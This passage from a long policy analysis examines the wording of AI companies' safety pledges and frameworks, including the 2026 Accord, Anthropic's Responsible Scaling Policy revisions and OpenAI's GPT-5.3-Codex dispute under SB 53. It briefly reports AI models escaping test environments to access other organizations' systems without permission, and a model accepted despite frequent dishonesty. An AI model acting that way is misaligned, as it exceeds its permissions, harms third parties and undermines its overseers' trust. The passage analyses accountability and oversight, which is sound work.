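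| What follows from a breach | The company fixes the problem | No penalty |

The verbs are the strongest part of the Accord, but news reports rendered them differently. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses "must" and "mandates", while Mascellino uses "should". A reader who filled in the grid from a news report could record a verb that is too strong or too weak. In their closing words, quoted by webindia123, the signatories say "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

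Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reproduces the first layer's clause, in which each company is to implement controls "to ensure that its models do not hack" technical systems or get into them in ways that nobody intended. The words "to ensure" describe the purpose of the controls, so the company has promised to have robust controls with that purpose. A single hack would not necessarily break this promise, because the company could say that its controls were robust and had failed anyway.

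That is a realistic dispute. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The Accord mentions monitoring during training and deployment, so a company might argue that a model undergoing tests between the two is not covered. The argument is weak, because testing is arguably part of training or of preparing to deploy, but a definition would have prevented it.

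The phrase "as intended" limits the outside audit much more. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, presumably by the company. A company with a modest monitoring system could pass every audit if the system worked as designed. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

Under the courts' test for agency rules, the Accord would look like a policy statement. Its wording is fairly firm, but a company faces no legal consequences for ignoring it, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Self-policing is the more accurate description, because American courts enforce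 the Constitution against the government. A moral obligation can still matter to executives who signed in public beside a president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning suggests political consequences but does not attach a penalty to any clause of the Accord.

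**The December deadlines.** On 3 December 2026, after the task force met with the companies, the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

The companies' promise of a board review is worded more weakly than their promise of minimum standards. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "committed to" having the standards in place but "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company whose board committee misses that date can still say it kept its promise, because it promised only to try.

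The new dates make the Accord much easier to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. A refusal to answer would not prove a breach, because no company promised to name its auditor, so outsiders know what evidence would settle the question but may not be able to get it. The deadline also covers only the hiring. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' leaders signed the Accord, but the White House published the December statement itself, so a company that missed a date could dispute how the White House had described its promise.

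### The same promise in 2023 and 2024

All three sets of pledges include outside scrutiny, so that clause is a good one to compare. In July 2023, the seven companies at the White House committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) described the commitments as "meant to ensure their AI products are safe before release", but the clause only requires testing. A company could bring in outside experts, learn that its model had a serious flaw and release it without fixing the flaw, and it would still have kept the promise to test.

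The matching sentence from Seoul is softer. The companies' risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". This is only a recommendation to consider the results, and "as appropriate" allows exceptions. On its own, the sentence would let a company avoid outside evaluation entirely, but the companies reaffirmed red-teaming in a separate paragraph of the same document.

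The Accord of 2026 has the firmest structure for outside scrutiny, since it calls for an independent auditor who reports to the board. But the Accord focuses that scrutiny on the company's controls, while the 2023 clause focuses it on the model itself, which matters most.

The Seoul text is better in other respects. It had a deadline from the start: the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to act, since Wildeford, writing from that summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

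It also contains the most demanding promise in the three texts. Each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The company sets those thresholds itself, which is a large weakness. But a note to the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so the drafters had evidently thought about the observation test.

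### Pledges as first drafts of law

The main argument for such pledges is that legislators can copy the ones that work. In both 2023 and 2024, companies promised to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. The shared wording doesn't prove that the pledges caused the law, and security experts would have recommended the same thing. But California could write that duty knowing that the major developers had already publicly accepted it. Stelling and colleagues found that emerging legislation increasingly relies on the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit.

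Wildeford adds that trying a rule voluntarily shows whether it is workable before a government imposes it on everyone. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act as an example of what can go wrong without such a trial. Full environmental reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. A badly designed audit requirement could likewise produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

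He also sees the weakness in this argument. Aviation had decades to turn airline practices into regulations, and engineers could learn from accidents. In 1911 a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed and killed 78 people, and the state passed its first dam safety law in response. AI is moving much faster, and a bad enough AI accident might leave no chance to legislate afterwards.

A pledge can also take the place of a law. The Accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the Accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions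 about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The empty rows in the grid limit the Accord's usefulness as a first draft of a law. Congress could copy the four layers almost word for word, but it would have to decide which models they cover, how often audits happen, what counts as a robust control and what the penalty is for not having one.

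## Look for the clauses that let the company out

Suppose Acme, the hypothetical developer that promised an outside retest of any model scoring above 50% on Test B, adds "Acme may revise this policy at any time" to the end of its policy. The promise still has a firm verb, a clear trigger and a deadline. But if a new model scores 60% on a Friday, Acme can raise the trigger to 70% over the weekend and release the model on Monday without a retest, all without breaking its policy.

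An escape clause is often a long way from the promise it weakens. It may be in an introduction, a definition or an appendix. GovAI found the most important one in a footnote to Anthropic's old safety policy. A reader has to search the whole document before relying on any sentence in it.

### Six kinds of escape clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains all the common kinds of escape clause. In the quotations below, "RSP" means the policy and "RSO" means the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of it.

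| Kind of clause | Anthropic's wording | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Right to amend | "Changes to the RSP will be proposed by the CEO and RSO" | Anthropic can change any promise if its board approves |
| Competitor exception | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Anthropic can end a safety delay when a rival catches up |
| Self-judged trigger | "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" | Anthropic decides whether the duty has begun |
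| Discretionary standard | "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" | Two executives decide whether the safety work is good enough |
| Limited scope | "all publicly deployed models as of the coverage date" | Anthropic can leave many internal models out of its risk reports |
| Redaction | "include but are not limited to" | Anthropic can withhold material for reasons it has not listed |

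The right to amend matters most because Anthropic can use it to change every other clause. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of changes by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't promise a waiting period. SB 53 would require a published justification only if Anthropic changed its legal framework, and this policy probably isn't that framework.

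Companies do sometimes declare that a model has crossed a safety threshold, even when the decision is theirs alone and acting on it is expensive. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" cyber level, and Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. But OpenAI was already rewriting its framework as Astra approached that threshold, so the next model may face a different one.

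Anthropic promises outside review of a risk report, its regular assessment of the dangers of its models, only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic judges both conditions itself. For the second, it is enough that any one of the chief executive, the RSO, the board or the trust considers the report significantly redacted, so the trustees can insist on a review that the executives would rather avoid. Anthropic could also avoid the review by publishing more of the report, which would benefit readers.

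Limits on scope are harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers every model the public can use. It must also include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It includes any other internal model only if it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already reported. Outsiders rarely know which other internal models exist, so they would not know that one was missing.

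Redactions are at least visible. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each one, though it only "aims" to give a brief reason.

### How five companies' clauses compare

The table gives a notable clause from each company's published texts. Google DeepMind's entry comes from its Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's from its Frontier AI Framework and xAI's from its Risk Management Framework. All three date from 2025, so they may no longer be the versions that count under SB 53.

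| Company and text | Way out | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay a model only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safety measures | The board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it adds little risk and stay more protective than the rival |
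| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, partly by "holistic judgment" | OpenAI must publish material changes to the framework |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Nothing in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Meta lists the scenarios in advance |
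| xAI, August 2025 | xAI accepts a model that is dishonest in just under half of cases on a test called MASK | The test and the limit are public |

OpenAI's competitor exception is the best drafted. It applies only if a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI says publicly that it is lowering its safeguards, and those safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Google's clause has no such conditions. If one small developer ignored the protocols, Google could argue that the field had not adopted them.

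Meta's exception is less obvious because its clause does not mention competitors. But if a rival already sells a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, an equally capable model from Meta arguably enables nothing unique, so Meta could keep developing it. xAI's standard is precise enough for anyone to check, but so lenient that a very dishonest model could pass.

Anthropic's two promises to delay a highly capable model don't cover a close race with a reckless competitor, which is probably the most likely situation. One applies if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic were in a close race with three careful companies and one reckless one, the first promise wouldn't apply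 because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead, and the second wouldn't apply because of the reckless company. A third promise, to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable, requires a "significant effort" but no delay.

### The illusory promise

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when it leaves performance entirely to the person who made it, and courts won't treat it as a commitment. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor got a woman to guarantee her husband's debt and said he would hold off collecting "until such time as I want my money". New York's highest court held that he had promised nothing, because he could have demanded his money the next morning. The woman did not have to pay, even though he had waited about two years.

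A safety framework is usually not a contract, but the contract-law doctrine of illusory promises is still a useful way to test it. A reader can ask whether the company could do whatever it wanted and still truthfully say it had kept its word.

Discretion alone does not make a promise illusory. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping center if he could line up leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never been bound. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. He could reject them only if he was honestly dissatisfied with them, not because he had found cheaper land.

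The same duty of good faith would limit a safety trigger that the company judges for itself. If its own scientists had concluded that a model crossed a threshold, executives could not honestly decide otherwise just because the launch date was close. But proving bad faith would require internal emails or a witness, so the duty is most useful where someone can demand documents.

A notice requirement limits a company's right to amend its terms. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, reserved the right to change its online terms at any time, effective as soon as it posted the changes. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas held that this made the company's arbitration clause illusory. The Texas Supreme Court had upheld an employer's arbitration program in *In re Halliburton* (2002) because the employer had to give ten days' notice of any change and could not apply the change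 to disputes it already knew about.

*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) involved a promise even closer to a safety policy. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would find them other positions if it eliminated their jobs, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. Several years later, it ended the policy without showing that such a change had occurred. The California Supreme Court allowed this because the policy had lasted a reasonable time and the managers had reasonable notice. But the company had to follow the policy while it was in force, so the promise was not illusory.

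Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in situations that its promises about competitors don't cover. This may well describe what its executives would do, but it doesn't commit them to a pause. Good faith would require only some honest thought. Anthropic could discuss a pause for an afternoon, reject it and carry on.

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises to keep its practices in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic can drop the safeguard, but the clause still binds it. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a choice between two actions is a real promise if each action would be a real burden. Suppose Anthropic reports in March that it reviews every change its models make to the company's code, and then stops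 these reviews in April. If ending the reviews is a noteworthy change, Anthropic breaks its promise unless it discloses the change, generally in its next report.

Anthropic's right to amend is between the Blockbuster and Halliburton terms. The company has to publish the new text and a list of changes, which Blockbuster did not promise, but it can do so on the day the changes take effect. Even two weeks' notice would help, because employees and journalists could object before the changes took effect.

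### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a discussion of the policy's central promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's models advance faster than its safeguards. GovAI notes that the exception for competitors was narrow, since Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

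Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, made the exception much wider. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Previously, a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Under the new version, that ability only required Anthropic to evaluate the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said that the shorter interval had made its teams test often rather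 than well, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. Those reasons are plausible, but each change also gave the company more freedom.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On 14 May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated the ASL-3 protections the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that those few added little to the risk, but it should expect suspicion for relaxing a standard just before it had to meet it.

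Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with the central promise, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. Anthropic replaced that version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on 24 February 2026.

| Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will not train or deploy a dangerous model unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic explains in a risk report whether the benefits justify the risk, and promises to delay only in the two competitor scenarios |
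| Security must improve at the next level, to protect models from state-backed thieves | Anthropic recommends this security to the whole industry and promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections |
| Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, at a higher threshold |
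| The policy sets safeguards for two levels beyond current models | The policy sets them for the next level, and a public roadmap lists goals that are not "hard commitments" |

GovAI points out that Anthropic's starting position has reversed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if its competitors did less. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if its competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might produce the same result if everyone had perfect information. In practice, Anthropic usually won't know what its competitors are doing, and its default when unsure is now to go ahead.

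Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and it added some real duties. According to GovAI, no other leading developer was publishing structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. Risk reports also cover some models that the public cannot use.

The later amendments tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it promised to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles grew and overall progress stayed steady. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

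### The case for flexibility

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that if it paused and less careful companies didn't, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023, also argued that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training new models, perhaps for years, because it had no realistic way to protect them from state-backed hackers in time. The employees who judged the evidence knew this. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt enormous pressure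 to find that models were below the thresholds and that safeguards were on schedule.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models gave little help to someone making a biological weapon. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years in this position, unable to prove that its model is safe or to convince a government that it is dangerous. He expected that pausing alone during that time would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

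Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He thought public targets worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. The new roadmap has at least one early success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method that would find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as everyone in its public bug bounty program. Anthropic said it had finished on 6 October, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. It graded its own work, but it had stated the comparison and the deadline in advance.

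Some evidence supports the argument about honesty. In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, an admission that could have forced a pause under the old policy. OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence against the argument, because OpenAI declared the threshold crossed even though that made the release more expensive. The two cases are compatible if companies will admit to danger when they would have to pay for safeguards, but hesitate when they would have to stop indefinitely.

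### The critics' reply

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. If a company can drop a rule as soon as it becomes hard to follow, the rule never bound the company. He wrote of the new policy that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent."

The policy's text had always reserved Anthropic's right to revise it and included an exception for competitors, which Anthropic could cite in its defense. But the advertised scope was much larger, partly because of what employees said. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong,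 said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and that he had not promised they would never move. A lawyer could fairly make that distinction, but someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic in 2023 would probably have missed it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the misunderstanding and did little to correct it.

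Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was the right decision, but he still wanted Anthropic held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed, arguing that even when a company has a good reason to break a promise, other companies and governments will trust its next one less. He also objected to how Anthropic had described the old exception. If a promise depends on what competitors do, the company should say so prominently from the start.

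The critics are right about the pause. Anthropic removed the promise when its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within about two years, just when the promise would have started to matter. But the critics go too far if they mean the whole policy was empty. The biological safeguards cost money and annoyed customers, and Karnofsky doubts Anthropic would have built such good ones without the policy. The old policy seems to have bound Anthropic until complying became too burdensome.

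GovAI's researchers were fairly hostile to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises and leave out the risk reports.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

The incentive to write vaguely under SB 53 may already have had an effect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who wrote that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 as necessary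 for flexibility in a long reply to Calvin.

The compliance framework is decent evidence that legal force makes companies cautious. OpenAI's legal document is vaguer than its voluntary one about safeguards at the highest cyber level, which fits the same pattern.

Version 3.0 is much weaker evidence. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. By the time Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, it had already named a different document as its legal framework, so breaking the promise probably carried no fine. Competition and the cost of a long pause explain the change better than fear of enforcement by the Attorney General.

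Keeping some goals voluntary may therefore be useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a new policy framework on the pace of AI development. A company would hesitate to set that date if missing it by a week meant a fine of up to $1 million. Because the goal is voluntary, the public gets a date to check, though nobody can make Anthropic meet it.

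The incentive to promise less is weaker if the law sets a minimum. Under the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, a developer may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer still makes that judgment, but it can't remove the rule by publishing a new version of its policy. Competitors in the EU must also keep their risks acceptable, even if they haven't signed, which partly answers Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone.

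GovAI concluded from that complaint that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for laws that apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. But a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would also have overridden many state laws, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

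## Settle what ambiguous wording requires

A company and its critics can interpret an ambiguous sentence differently for months without noticing, until the difference matters for a particular model. Readers get no warning of this, as they do when a company reserves the right to change its policy.

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company rated a model High for cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and the accusation depended on one line in a table.

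### The disputed sentence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards for each rating. One instruction for a High cyber rating is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with details in Appendix C.2. These safeguards should stop a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, from doing severe harm while OpenAI's own staff are using it.

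The Midas Project read the sentence literally, as requiring the safeguards for a High cyber rating alone. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI took the quoted phrase from the next column of the same table, which describes the risks.

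The table below shows when each reading calls for safeguards on a model that OpenAI uses widely inside the company.

| Cyber rating | Long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| High | Absent | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| High | Not properly measured | Safeguards | Unclear |
| Below High | Present or absent | No safeguards | No safeguards |

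GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the third row. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability. It also admitted that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the report the safeguards require. OpenAI therefore complied only if its own reading of the wording was right.

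OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework in February, so its Preparedness Framework was the natural candidate for the document SB 53 covered. In the reply Nolan reports, OpenAI argued about the wording, not about whether the law covered the document.

### What the rules of interpretation favor

Judges interpret disputed wording by starting with its ordinary meaning, which favors the Midas Project. The sentence contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. The entry just above it limits safeguards against misuse to "external deployment", so OpenAI knew how to add a condition when it wanted one. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, told his followers that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz also called the passage unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

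A sentence that is clear in isolation can still mean something else in context. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the US Supreme Court read the words "established by the State" to include health insurance exchanges set up by the federal government, because a narrower reading would have undermined the law. OpenAI's best argument similarly relies on the document as a whole. The framework calls for safeguards that minimize the "associated risk", and the only misalignment risk it lists for a High cyber rating arises together with long-range autonomy. On that reading, if a model can't act alone for long, there is no such risk to minimize. Another table in the framework calls for a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category.

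The heading above the disputed sentence, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", helps OpenAI only a little. Elsewhere in the framework, models rated High "are required to have" effective safeguards before deployment, so it seems OpenAI must have safeguards but can choose which ones. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) takes a harsher view of the whole document, based on which actions it demands, encourages or merely allows. The framework does let OpenAI's chief executive accept any remaining risk, but a power to override a requirement doesn't show what the requirement is.

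Courts also try to avoid readings that leave some of a document's words without effect, which is a problem for OpenAI's reading. The disputed sentence refers to Appendix C.2, which lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that its safeguards are sufficient. One is that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", which OpenAI would prove with tests of long-range autonomy. If only autonomous models needed safeguards, this claim would never be useful. On the Midas Project's reading, every part has an effect. The cyber rating creates the duty, and OpenAI can meet it by proving that the model lacks autonomy. The other table extends the duty to autonomous models with a High rating in biology or self-improvement.

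The appendix also explains why the dispute matters in practice. Both readings let OpenAI skip further safeguards for a model that it has shown to lack autonomy. They differ when OpenAI doesn't have good tests and so can't prove the claim in the appendix. The Midas Project's reading would then require some other safeguard, while OpenAI's reading let it go ahead without one.

Past conduct is less helpful. When the parties to a contract have acted on one understanding of it before a dispute, courts give that understanding great weight. OpenAI had never given a model a High cyber rating before, so it had no earlier practice in such cases. But when it could not rule out that a model had an ability, its practice was to treat the ability as present. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied this practice to autonomy as well as to cyber ability, in which case GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards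 even on OpenAI's own reading.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. According to the system card, US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a post on OpenAI's developer site, Choi (2026) describes leaving the model alone for about 25 hours while it built a design tool. But building software from scratch is much easier than attacking a defended network, and the model solved none of the realistic multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. The harder problem for OpenAI is consistency, because it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from start to finish, which is very close to its definition of long-range autonomy.

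OpenAI also clarified its meaning in the system card, where it called the old wording "ambiguous" and promised to be more explicit in future versions. This clarification favors OpenAI only weakly, because courts give little weight to an author's later explanations. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to rely on a congressional committee's account of a vaccine law because the committee had written it the year after the law passed. Contract law likewise ignores what one party privately meant.

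OpenAI was probably right that the wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, came out ten months before anyone had a reason to take sides. Its author thought that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, the reading that the Midas Project later adopted, but added in a footnote that autonomy might also be necessary and that "it's not clear".

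When the other rules leave real doubt, courts applying contract law read the text against whoever drafted it, since the drafter could have been clearer. OpenAI wrote the framework, so this rule also favors the Midas Project's reading. The Midas Project hardly needs it, though, because ordinary meaning and the appendix already make that reading the better one.

### When doubt favors the defendant

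Reading a text against its drafter makes sense in a contract because the other party relied on words it had no part in writing. An SB 53 case would be different because the state would be seeking a penalty. In *Commissioner v. Acker* (1959), a tax case, the Supreme Court said that nobody should have to pay a penalty unless the words of the law plainly impose it.

Alexandru Bittner failed to file five annual reports that should have covered a total of 272 foreign bank accounts. The government sought a penalty of $10,000 for each account, or $2.72 million. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the law allowed $10,000 for each report, or $50,000. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that any remaining doubt should favor Bittner, but only one other justice joined that part of his opinion.

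OpenAI could argue that the same principle protects it, because if reasonable people disagreed about what its framework required, it had no fair warning that it was breaking the law. Courts accept this argument against regulators. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the agency's reading of its own rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but threw out the fine because the rule was too unclear to give the company fair warning.

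General Electric had not written the rule, however, whereas a company that complains of unclear warning in its own policy is responsible for the wording. The doubt in *Acker* and *Bittner* was also about what a statute meant, but SB 53 clearly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If every doubt about a framework favored the developer, the vaguest framework would be the safest one to publish. The Legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally. A court could reasonably rule either way. It might also adopt the Midas Project's reading but set a low penalty, since the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

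OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the sentence before the release and publishing a justification, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Mowshowitz found it awkward that pursuing OpenAI would punish the company for making a fairly good commitment and being honest about not meeting it.

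### How much an author's own reading deserves

OpenAI could also argue that it knows best what its framework means. American courts have long accepted a version of this argument from government agencies, and the leading case on its limits is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

James Kisor, a Marine veteran of the Vietnam War, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs turned him down. It granted the benefits after he reopened his case in 2006, but refused to backdate them to his first application. Under its regulation, backdating depended on whether his newly found service records were "relevant", and the department read that word narrowly. A lower court deferred to that reading.

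The Supreme Court sent the case back. It kept the practice of deferring to agencies but limited it to cases that meet several conditions:

- The rule is still genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried all the ordinary methods of interpretation.
- The agency's reading is reasonable.
- The reading is the agency's official position and draws on its expertise.
- The reading reflects the agency's "fair and considered judgment", which excludes one adopted for convenience in a dispute or one that takes people by surprise.

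OpenAI would meet some of these conditions. It published its reading in an official document, and judging a model's autonomy takes technical expertise. It also explained itself before the Midas Project made its accusation public, which is better than inventing an explanation in court. But the rules of interpretation probably settle the meaning without relying on OpenAI's reading. And in the document announcing the first model for which the wording mattered, OpenAI wrote that it had only "recently realized" the wording was a problem, so it's hard to call its reading a considered judgment formed in advance.

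One reason courts defer to an agency, the presumption that Congress wanted it to resolve such questions, also doesn't apply to a developer. SB 53 lets a developer write its own framework, but nothing in the law suggests that the developer should also decide what the framework meant after someone accuses it of a violation. The Preparedness Framework does give the Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether the framework covers a model, but not on what a covered model needs. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members.

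Four justices in *Kisor* would have ended deference, and Gorsuch, writing for them, objected to letting the author of a rule also act as its judge. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, makes much the same complaint about AI developers. She points out that no independent body can settle a dispute like this before a model ships. She prefers the approach used in accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards, rather than the companies being audited. Until AI has something similar, outsiders should weigh a developer's reading like any other argument.

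### Whether the Hugging Face incident called for a halt

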